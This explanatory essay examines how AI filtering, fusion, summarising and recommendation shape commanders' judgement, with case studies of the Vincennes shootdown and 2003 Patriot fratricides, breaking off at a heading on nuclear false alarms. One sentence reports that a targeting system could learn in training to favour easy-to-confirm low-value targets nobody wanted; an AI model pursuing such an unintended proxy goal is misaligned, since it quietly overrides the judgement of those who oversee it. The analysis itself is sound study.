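# How AI-mediated information affects human judgement in military command and control

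## How sensing, decision and action are linked in military command

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems by which a military commander directs forces. Commanders of large formations seldom see the fighting. Soldiers, aircraft and sensors report what they find, a staff of officers sorts and combines the reports, and the commander decides on the result. Orders then travel back down by much the same route. People once did all of the sorting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, dates computerised decision aids to the 1970s. Software built on artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of the work. An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) sorts, fuses or summarises information, or recommends actions, and formally leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without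 a human decision.

According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the American military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages. Each of these tasks affects what information officers have when they approve a strike, how certain it looks and how long they have to consider it, even though none involves firing a weapon.

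### The chain of command, the kill chain and the OODA loop

Authority runs down a chain of command, in which each commander answers to one superior and directs several subordinates. In a typical army, a few battalions of several hundred soldiers each make up a brigade, and a few brigades make up a division, which a general commands. Each level has its own headquarters and staff. The headquarters keep a shared operating picture, a display of forces, targets and events.

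The kill chain is a model of a single strike. Its steps are to find a target, fix its position, track it, target it (decide its value and choose a weapon), engage it, and assess the damage. Officers call it a chain because a break at any step stops the whole process. The OODA loop, which the American colonel John Boyd devised, describes how someone makes decisions. They observe, orient, decide, and act, then observe what the action has changed. "Orient" covers the work between receiving a report and choosing a response, mainly interpreting the report.

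A fighter pilot can carry out the whole loop, from sensing to action, alone. In a division, hundreds of people and machines share the loop, and each may be able to observe only what the previous one passes on. A filter is any step, human or machine, that determines which information goes on to the next level.

### One report, up and down

An invented case shows how many filters information can pass through. At 05:40 a small reconnaissance drone flies over a river bridge. Its camera records six trucks under trees and a dozen people on foot nearby. The radio link has little bandwidth, so a detection program on board transmits only frames in which an object scores above a set threshold. The trucks score well above it. The people, half hidden by leaves, score above it in two frames out of ninety, so the program drops most of what the camera recorded of them.

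A drone operator watching a video feed might type, "Six trucks, possibly fuel, halted at bridge, some people on foot, can't tell if armed." In putting what he sees into words, he leaves out the colour of the trucks because it doesn't seem important to him.

At battalion headquarters an intelligence sergeant, or a program doing the sergeant's job, merges this with a radio intercept from the previous evening in which an enemy supply officer promised fuel by morning. Each item makes the other more convincing. The merged entry, "six fuel trucks, people nearby", omits the word "possibly" and the age of the intercept. That age is part of the intercept's provenance, the record of where information came from, when it was collected and who has changed it since.

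Brigade headquarters receives 140 entries that hour. A ranking program scores vehicles by type and puts trucks below guns, so the entry ranks 31st and the watch officer doesn't reach it until 06:25. At division, a language model or a tired captain summarizes the brigade's log on one page for the morning briefing. The entry becomes "fuel convoy halted at bridge", with no mention of the people on foot.

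At 07:00 the general sees an icon on the map and, beside it, three courses of action, which are plans that a staff or a system offers a commander to choose from. She can have artillery now, aircraft at 07:30 or an armed drone at 07:45. The list does not include sending the reconnaissance drone back for another look. She picks the artillery and adds that she wants the bridge left standing, because her own tanks need to cross it tomorrow.

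Her order now goes back through the same headquarters in reverse. The division staff write "destroy convoy, do not damage bridge" and leave out any mention of the tanks. Brigade merges the order with two other fire missions and ranks it second. A program that matches weapons to targets proposes a battery and a type of shell, and the battery waits ten minutes for a friendly patrol to get clear. The battery commander can spare the bridge only by shelling the approach road, and he has no reason to think the road matters because nobody told him about the tanks. Mission command, the practice of telling subordinates the aim and letting them choose the means, depends on such reasons reaching them. The shells land at 07:25. The drone then returns to assess the damage, and its first image starts a new report.

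Nobody in this story lied or broke a rule, and people could have done every step without a computer. One fault was that nobody tracked the trucks between 05:40 and 07:25. The icon on the general's map stood still because no new data had come in, but it would have looked the same if the convoy had not moved.

### Selecting, fusing, summarising, recommending

AI can do four things to this flow. It can select which items to pass on, fuse items from different sources into a single object or assessment, summarise many words or images in fewer, and recommend by ranking targets or proposing what to do about them.

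These functions fail in different ways. Selection loses whole items. Fusion can make evidence look independently confirmed when it is not, as when two reports based on one intercept are counted as two sources. Summaries tend to leave out qualifying words, and recommendations do not show the plans that nobody generated. Commercial products combine these functions. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir, which brings together data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Palantir says the platform also notifies users automatically when the data meet rules they have set, so it both fuses and selects. Vendors advertise large language models, the programs behind chatbots, for drafting briefings.

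*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) holds that systems which aggregate and display battlefield data, such as the TITAN ground station, improve a commander's awareness, while systems used in the decision phase, such as the Pentagon's Thunderforge project, change the decision itself. This distinction seems too neat. The brigade's ranking program didn't recommend any action, but it contributed a good deal to the general hearing about the trucks at seven instead of six.

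A single system may also perform all four functions in one session. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, gives a worked example. Analysts ask a system for targets. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social-media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. On learning that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already on station. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The system flags this and revises its estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the estimated harm against letting the target go.

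This system attaches its sources and shows bad news plainly, yet the memo concludes that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Arthur Holland Michel gives one reason in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross. One program can now merge several analytical steps, each of which used to involve a person, into one output, and the user's part may shrink to approving or rejecting a finished plan. The user is then deciding whether to rely on the system at all, and that decision gets harder with every step the system has taken over. In the drone story, part of the report could be lost at the sergeant, the watch officer or the captain, but any of them might also have asked about the people on foot.

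### What is shown and what is left out

Suppose the detection program had labelled the six trucks as tanks. The label would have come with an image, a position and a time. Anyone along the way could have opened the image and seen trucks, and the next drone over the bridge would have shown them too. An item that never reaches the screen is harder to catch, because nothing prompts people to check or shows them where to look.

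Staff sometimes do discover that information is missing. If a patrol that reports every hour goes quiet, a good watch officer notices the gap. A source outside the filter may supply the missing item, or the enemy may attack from an area that looked empty on the map. But these discoveries depend on luck or on an expectation that somebody already had. The ICRC study lists uncertainty about things that exist but aren't visible in the data among the kinds that are very hard or impossible to convey to a user. Omissions are also harder to learn from. Staff correct the wrong labels they see, and developers can retrain the program on those corrections, but a dropped report usually prompts no complaint.

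Losses of this sort compound. Suppose that the drone crew, the battalion, the brigade and the division each pass on 90% of the warnings that matter and reach them. The share that arrives on the general's desk is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66%. Each headquarters can claim, truthfully, to miss only one warning in ten, and the general still misses one in three. For 90% to arrive, each level would have to pass about 97.4%.

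Armies accept this filtering because the alternative, an unfiltered flow of reports, is worse. Tolk and Kunde wrote in *Decision Support Systems* (2010), a paper first presented at a conference in 2000, that the problem had once been getting information and was now finding the right piece in the mass of it. In an invented example, 100 of a day's 10,000 reports matter, and each of the four levels passes on 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The general receives about 66 reports that matter and 16 that don't, so about four in five are worth her time, compared with one in a hundred at the start. Nothing she receives points to the 34 important reports that were removed. The better the filters are at removing irrelevant reports, the more trustworthy their output looks, and the less anyone feels the need to ask what else they removed.

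On these figures, one program that replaced all four levels and passed 85% of the warnings would do much better than the human chain. But a second report of the same threat helps less when the levels make the same errors. If the four levels err independently, a second report raises the chance that at least one arrives to 88%. If all four run the same program, they will tend to drop the same things. In the extreme case, the first level removes ten warnings in a hundred and the others remove none, so 90 arrive. But the ten missing warnings are all of one kind, such as people half hidden under trees, and a second report of such people will be dropped too.

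### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People show it when they follow wrong advice and when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. Calibrated trust means relying on a source as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants.

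It is hard to judge when to rely on a decision aid because its accuracy can vary with conditions. A detector might identify vehicles correctly 95% of the time at noon and 60% at dusk, while an officer working unaided manages 75% at both times. She should rely on the detector at noon and on her own judgement at dusk. If she has been told only that it is "about 80% accurate" and always follows it, she shows automation bias at dusk. If one bad evening leads her to stop using it altogether, she shows algorithm aversion at noon. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studies both errors, comparing people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on a hypothetical target-identification task. Some of the help in the experiment comes from an algorithm and some from a human analyst, so distrust of machines can be distinguished from distrust of advice in general.

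A confidence score on the screen measures how well an object matches patterns in earlier data, and the ICRC study calls it an imperfect guide to whether the system is right in a given case. The study cites a 2021 report in the magazine Defense One about a US Air Force targeting program that appeared to succeed 90% of the time but had a real success rate closer to 25%. Small differences in how sensors collect data can cause such a gap. Accuracy also varies with the type of question. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which good models and direct observations are lacking. Physical laws can be used to predict where a shell will land, but no system can remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do next. Both predictions may look the same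 on a display.

Experience helps with some of this. An officer who checks a hundred flagged trucks learns how often the flag is wrong, but she learns nothing about unflagged trucks unless someone searches for them separately.

### Talbert's triage argument

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that AI searches imagery and flags likely targets faster than people can check independently. Under pressure to act quickly, commanders end up deciding on whatever the system ranks highest, and what it ranks low drops out before they have weighed anything. Military doctrine sets out who may decide and how commanders may delegate, but it assumes that the person deciding can see the options. A commander can therefore hold full authority and follow every procedure, yet have only one option to choose from.

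Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. In automation bias, as he describes it, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other targets. Talbert argues that training people to be sceptical therefore won't fix the trap, because it only helps them choose among options they can see. He wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He also blames institutions more than software. In his view, officers will treat deliberation as a delay wherever evaluations reward speed, regardless of how the screen is designed.

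His best evidence comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras for a role-player from the other team. The role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. This didn't fit what the model had learned, so the system ranked that camera below others with more confident matches. Another sensor later suggested that the role-player had left, and an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the role-player by a slightly uneven walk.

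Talbert rightly offers this single anecdote from an exercise as an illustration rather than proof. It closely fits the pattern of errors by omission. Recovery depended on a sensor outside the triage, and without it the team would presumably have kept watching the wrong cameras with no sign of a problem. The anecdote also shows that demoting footage is less severe than deleting it, since the footage still existed and somebody had a reason to go back to it.

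Talbert's argument faces two objections. First, automation bias, as usually defined, already includes missing what the machine did not flag, so the boundary is less sharp than he suggests. The distinction then depends on whether the person had some other way to see the missing item. A pilot who overlooks a fault because no alarm sounded still had the gauge in front of him, but the general in the drone story had no second view of the bridge. Second, human staffs have always narrowed the options, and a commander who chooses among three plans has never seen the fourth. Talbert accepts that the failure is an old one and claims only that AI speeds it up. Software could, however, make omissions easier to trace. A general can telephone the captain who cut the page and ask what he left out, but the captain may have forgotten. Software can keep a complete list of everything it demoted, provided that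 somebody asked for the list when ordering the system and that somebody has time to read it.

### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay take a more hopeful view. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and matches these to the four phases of the OODA loop. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from available data, so recognising a face counts as prediction, as does forecasting the weather. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, which they call the specification of payoffs. For example, concluding that the trucks at a bridge carry fuel is a prediction, while deciding that burning the fuel is worth some risk to the bridge and to people nearby is a judgement.

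They argue that machine learning increases demand for judgement, much as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. As prediction gets easier, organisations will make many more predictions, and each one needs somebody to decide what the possible outcomes are worth. They find the same pattern in military history. Machines took over much of the acting in the industrial age and much of the observing in the digital age, and each time the work shifted to another part of the loop, which often needed more people than before.

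Goldfarb and Lindsay allow an exception where people can specify in advance exactly which action should follow which prediction. One judgement can then cover thousands of cases, and the machine can act alone. Tolk and Kunde had a similar category of simple decisions, taken from a NATO handbook, in which "to know is to decide". Judgement that can be settled in advance tends to be concentrated at the top of an organisation, while judgement that cannot be settled in advance spreads down to whoever is looking at the screen. For Goldfarb and Lindsay, the prospects for automation therefore depend on how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgement is. Logistics suits machines because it has good data and clear goals, both of which strategy and command lack. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but involve hard judgements, so they need people and machines together. Goldfarb and Lindsay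 mark the combination of clear goals and poor data as risky, and give a targeting error as their example. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), the later version of the argument, adds that good data and good judgement both become more valuable, and that war may supply too little of either.

The two are hard to separate, because a system that ranks options has already applied a view of what matters. According to the ICRC study, software can rank targets only after it has numbers for things like military significance, which no sensor measures. In the drone example, the trucks came 31st because someone had decided that trucks matter less than guns. A machine-learning system may apply a preference that nobody chose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system could learn during training to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm over valuable ones that are not,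 even though no officer wanted that.

The objection reaches further than ranking. Take the program on the drone, which does nothing except pass frames on or drop them. Let p be the probability that a frame shows something important, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the frame on is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which comes to

p > F / (F + M)

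If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the program should alert the operator to anything it rates as more than 10% likely to be a real detection. If the two are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. Whoever sets it at 50% is in effect treating losing sight of a dozen people on foot as no worse than wasting a minute of an operator's time. Choosing the threshold in a settings file is therefore a judgement about payoffs in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense.

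Their framework can accommodate this. They write that the open question for any AI is who makes the judgements and when, and a threshold is a judgement that someone made early. But their conclusion becomes less reassuring, because judgement can matter more even if much of it has moved from the general to an engineer who set the numbers a year earlier and knew nothing about the bridge. In Georgia Tech's account of the research, Lindsay asks whether parts of judgement might also be automated. Thresholds already automate some of it, in a narrow sense. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) also concludes that people will matter more, but from nearly the opposite premise. It argues that AI cannot effectively or reliably complement human understanding of the strategic environment, let alone replace it.

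*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as a resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest, so greater demand for it does not produce more. It also holds that a novice uses up judgement faster than a veteran in the same situation. On this view, a commander has good reason to let a system handle part of the surveillance analysis and save her judgement for the decisions that need it. Delegating does conserve her judgement, particularly when she is tired. The benefit is largest when the system sorts every object and potential target in her theatre, but its thresholds and weights then determine most of what she will later have a chance to judge.

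## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Investigators have reconstructed American air-defence accidents from 1988 and 2003 in enough detail to separate what the computers recorded from what people believed. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but the crew reported that it was diving. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriot system had mislabelled both aircraft, and the crews acted on those labels. Both systems ran on rules that people had written in advance, not on machine learning.

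### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. The fullest account of its use that day is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded each aircraft's track second by second. The tapes also recorded many of the operators' button presses, but not those made at the consoles of the captain and two of his senior officers.

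The airliner took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats. Its radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" because task-force orders required that label for every track that began in Iran. Three minutes later one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks where the crew were reading their screens.

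A transponder answers an electronic challenge with a code. Flight 655 answered throughout with Mode III code 6760, a type of reply that any aircraft can send. At about 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a different reply, Mode II code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped to send Mode II. The supervisor's device picked up replies from one chosen distance, and he had to adjust it by hand to follow a moving aircraft. He had set it on the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards him. Nobody identified the source of the Mode II reply, but Fogarty thought it could have been a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

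Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large shared screens. Several of the crew also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14. The staff there denied it, though Fogarty thought they probably had made the report. The crew therefore thought they had two independent confirmations that the aircraft was an F-14, when it was not.

The error about height came later. The table sets the tapes beside what members of the crew said at the time or remembered afterwards.

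| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height on the tapes (feet) | Height the crew gave (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| about 30 | 7,000 | 7,000, in a radio warning |
| 20 | about 10,000 | 10,000, in a radio warning |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700, as an air controller remembered it |
| 10 (launch) | 12,500 to 13,000 | 7,800, as a radar tracker remembered it |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000, as the missile supervisor remembered it |

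Until the aircraft was 20 miles away, the crew read out its correct, rising heights in their radio warnings. The height reports that the captain, Will Rogers, heard were also correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped to maintain the air picture, began calling over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after his first such call. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners mistook the numbers for heights, or that he might have mixed up the two figures on his read-out. One remembered height, 7,800 feet, does match the tapes, but for a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling.

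Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and his attention during that time was mostly on the boats.

### The reassigned track number

A different explanation for the false descent involves the reuse of a track number. Ships that share a data link give each contact a track number so they can all refer to the same aircraft. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a link message from a British destroyer gave the number 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

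According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft.

The tapes partly support this. One Vincennes operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at about 10:22, and its speed was 448 knots. Crew members later gave the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, although it was flying at about 380. Some also remembered a descent that began at 20 to 25 miles, roughly where the airliner was when the operator looked at the wrong track.

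Other details fit the mix-up less well. The number 4474 left the system about 40 seconds after that look, before the coordinator began his calls, and the coordinator remembered noticing the change of number. The timeline in the US Department of Defense investigation lists no question from Rogers about 4474. Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover", but only in the sense that 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once, which does not address the reuse of 4474. The mix-up probably explains the wrong speed better than it explains the calls in the last half-minute. In either case, the computer handled the numbers as its designers intended, and people who were busy with a gunfight had to notice any change.

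### Expecting an attack

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. An Iraqi aircraft had struck the frigate USS Stark in 1987. An Iranian patrol plane to the west had just turned towards the Vincennes, as it might to guide an attacker.

Radio challenges also gave crews more experience of military aircraft than of commercial ones. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were commercial. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. Because ships challenged only the aircraft they already suspected, crews learned a good deal about fighters but almost nothing about how often a harmless aircraft could look suspicious.

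One display strengthened the expectation. The air corridor from Bandar Abbas was 20 miles wide, but the large screen showed it as a single line, slightly out of place. The airliner was well inside the corridor, a little over three miles from the true centre line, but Rogers thought its distance from the centre line was unusual for an airliner.

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how trained operators could report the opposite of what their screens showed. They called it "scenario fulfillment" and said that the coordinator, once sure he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. He called out his reports at every gap in the voice traffic because he feared his superiors would forget the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the correct height on a read-out directly in front of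 him, but passed on the height he had heard called out. He explained afterwards that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

Three possible checks failed in the same few minutes. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The task-force commander agreed to the engagement, but he had no usable live data link and could judge only from the ship's reports. On the Sides, two operators took the contact for a scheduled airliner, and their captain, David Carlson, saw a steady climb and no fighter radar. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he correctly judged the aircraft civilian but kept quiet because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his. This was an indirect form of automation bias, since Carlson deferred to a machine that he could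 not see.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the matter. He thought the decisive facts were that an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was closing on a ship in combat and ignoring warnings. Rogers's conduct is some evidence against Crowe's view. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because nobody had detected the electronic emissions of a fighter. He might have waited again if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing.

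### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Soon after the accident, a simple version of the story took hold, in which the machine was right and the crew overruled it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that the operators had been blamed for misreading the radar data. This is fair with regard to the aircraft's altitude. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

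Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no identification to overrule. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense investigation, Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The radar operators could not judge a contact's size. The computer held a position, a speed, a height and a transponder code that fighters can also send. The only identities in the system were those people had typed in, first "assumed enemy" and then "F-14", and the screens displayed them as clearly as the measurements.

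The aircraft's altitude was also hard to see. The large screens could not show it live, so operators had to select the track at a console and look at a small read-out. Rogers had his own screen set to show the boats and preferred to rely on officers who had more practice with the read-outs. A person looking at the main displays would have seen a track labelled as an F-14, off the centre of the airway and closing on the ship, with no sign of whether it was climbing or descending.

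Later reports passed the same errors up the chain of command. The ship announced that it had shot down an F-14, and a message that evening still gave the aircraft's height as 7,800 feet and descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed that Crowe's first public account wrongly described the airliner as diving, outside its corridor and flying too fast. At the time, the tapes with the correct figures were on their way to a laboratory in Virginia.

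### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In Iraq in 2003 its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, but the aircraft's transponder did not answer. The crew followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both airmen.

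The symbol came from criteria in the Patriot's computer. The pilots' forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)* reproduces the paragraphs of the official summary that explain them. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The board also faulted the firing rules and raised concerns about crew training, which taught people to react quickly and engage early.

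The American and British accounts emphasised different causes. US Central Command, in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, with the transponder one of several contributory factors. The British account seems more complete, because a failed transponder explains why the Tornado could not identify itself as friendly but not why the computer classified it as a missile.

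The battery was also working on its own, with little chance of outside help. FlightGlobal reported that its operators were newly trained and that parts of its communications equipment were still in transit to the Gulf.

The second aircraft was an F/A-18 flown by Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). He was also killed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

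The Patriot crews had very little time if they believed the screen. For example, an anti-radiation missile that flies at 700 metres a second and first appears 35 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. The crew must fire well before that, so it has less than a quarter of the time that Rogers had.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three shortfalls. First, the military transponder system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, the links between Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were too weak for them to compare what they were tracking. Third, the way the Patriot operated was a poor match for this war. Its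 operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The Board accepted that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two mistaken shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which sounds like an excellent record. But they have to be set against nine correct engagements:

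2 / (2 + 9) = 0.18

About 18% of these engagements were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same rate of error per flight would have made the figure about 0.2%. A crew trained for that hypothetical war would have been right to trust the symbol almost without question, but the same crew, using the same software, needed to be much more suspicious in the actual war. If nobody is firing anti-radiation missiles, every symbol for one is false, however rarely it appears.

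### Who decided what the aircraft was

The Navy and the Army had divided the work between software and crew differently. On the Vincennes, the software measured tracks and the crew identified them. The crew had switched on some automatic rules, including one that would mark very fast, high-flying tracks as assumed enemies, but the airliner was far too slow to trigger it. Only the captain and his tactical action officer could release a weapon, and Rogers turned the firing key himself. In the Patriot battery, the software identified each track and displayed the result as a symbol, and the crew had to decide whether to act on it.

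The Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, but the Vincennes crew had plenty of control under the Navy's arrangement and still made their mistake. In the last two minutes, an operator pressed the button that requests radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times, because the officer who had to authorise it kept choosing the wrong sequence and getting the message "select weapon". The crew had to carry out these steps themselves, but no step required them to check the aircraft's height again. More control would have helped the Patriot crew only if they had also had something to check the symbol against, such as a link to another radar or a view of the track's speed and descent beside the profile of a real missile.

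### What a display can correct

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that after the Vincennes inquiry the Pentagon promised changes that included modifying the displays. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and Fogarty wanted the transponder device to follow the selected track automatically. Both are good repairs, because the ship already had the correct information but it had not reached the people who needed it. An upward arrow beside the track would have shown everyone in the room that the aircraft was climbing, contrary to what the coordinator was saying. Fogarty's change might have prevented the aircraft from being labelled an F-14.

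Neither would have removed the "assumed enemy" label, which came from an order, or shown Rogers what the pilot intended, which no sensor on the ship could measure. A strong expectation might also have outweighed a clear arrow, as it outweighed the read-out in front of Rogers's air-defence adviser.

The fault in the Patriot lay in the criteria the computer used to classify objects. Displaying the same symbol more clearly would have done harm, because the crew would have believed it sooner. A display could have helped by showing how the computer had reached its classification. If it had read "Missile, because it is descending quickly towards you" instead of only "Missile", the crew might have asked what else descends towards an airbase.

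### From written rules to machine learning

The evidence about human behaviour applies fairly well to newer systems. Carlson's deference to Aegis, the coordinator's certainty and the Patriot crew's trust in a symbol did not depend on how the software worked. With any classifier, false alarms can make up a large share of the hostile labels when real enemies are rare. However, because investigators study accidents, these cases don't show how often crews caught a wrong label in time.

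The evidence about the software applies less well to a classifier that has learned from examples. The Tornado met a written list of conditions, and the British board could read the list, see that it was too broad and say how to tighten it. A learned classifier has no such list, so investigators would have to test it on many altered tracks to find out what caused its mistake, and engineers who retrained it would have to check that they had not created a new error elsewhere.

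A machine-learning model might have done better than the crew in the Strait of Hormuz. By weighing the climb, the transponder code, the corridor and the late departure together, it could have rated an airliner as likely. Much would have depended on its training data. If engineers had trained it on the month's 150 challenges, of which 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners, it might well have learned to classify such a contact as an F-14.

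## Nuclear false alarms and AI in nuclear warning systems

The Patriot crews had less than a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. Officers who watch for a nuclear missile attack have several minutes, but every alarm so far has been false, because no such attack has ever happened. Three of these false alarms, from 1979, 1980 and 1983, are fairly well documented. None involved machine learning, but they show how a false warning reaches a national leader's advisers and what it takes to stop one. Governments face both questions again as they debate how much of the warning work to give to AI.

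### From the sensor to the president

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives the warning times for several kinds of sensor that the United States built during the Cold War.

| Sensor | What it detects | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program satellites | heat from a missile's exhaust at launch | 25 to 30 minutes |
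| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars | missiles in flight | about 15 minutes |
| 474N radars | missiles from submarines near the coast | 3 to 7 minutes |

In 1979 the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD's computers sent a summary to the command centre in the Pentagon, a reserve centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If a display needed discussion, duty officers held a telephone conference. A more worrying display led to a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers. The final stage, the "missile attack conference", would bring in the president.

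The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reported 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, 148 about displays that might have meant an attack, and five threat assessment conferences. There had never been a missile attack conference. According to the National Security Archive, one of the five threat assessment conferences followed an October 1979 alarm in which a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile.

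Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Detecting and assessing the attack, holding the conferences and transmitting the order would take up the rest of the half-hour. If the missile came from a submarine near the coast, the president might have no time to decide.

These minutes mattered more from the late 1970s, when "launch under attack" entered American war plans. This option lets the president fire missiles before the enemy's warheads land, relying on sensors alone. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that it weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

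### November 1979: test data on live screens

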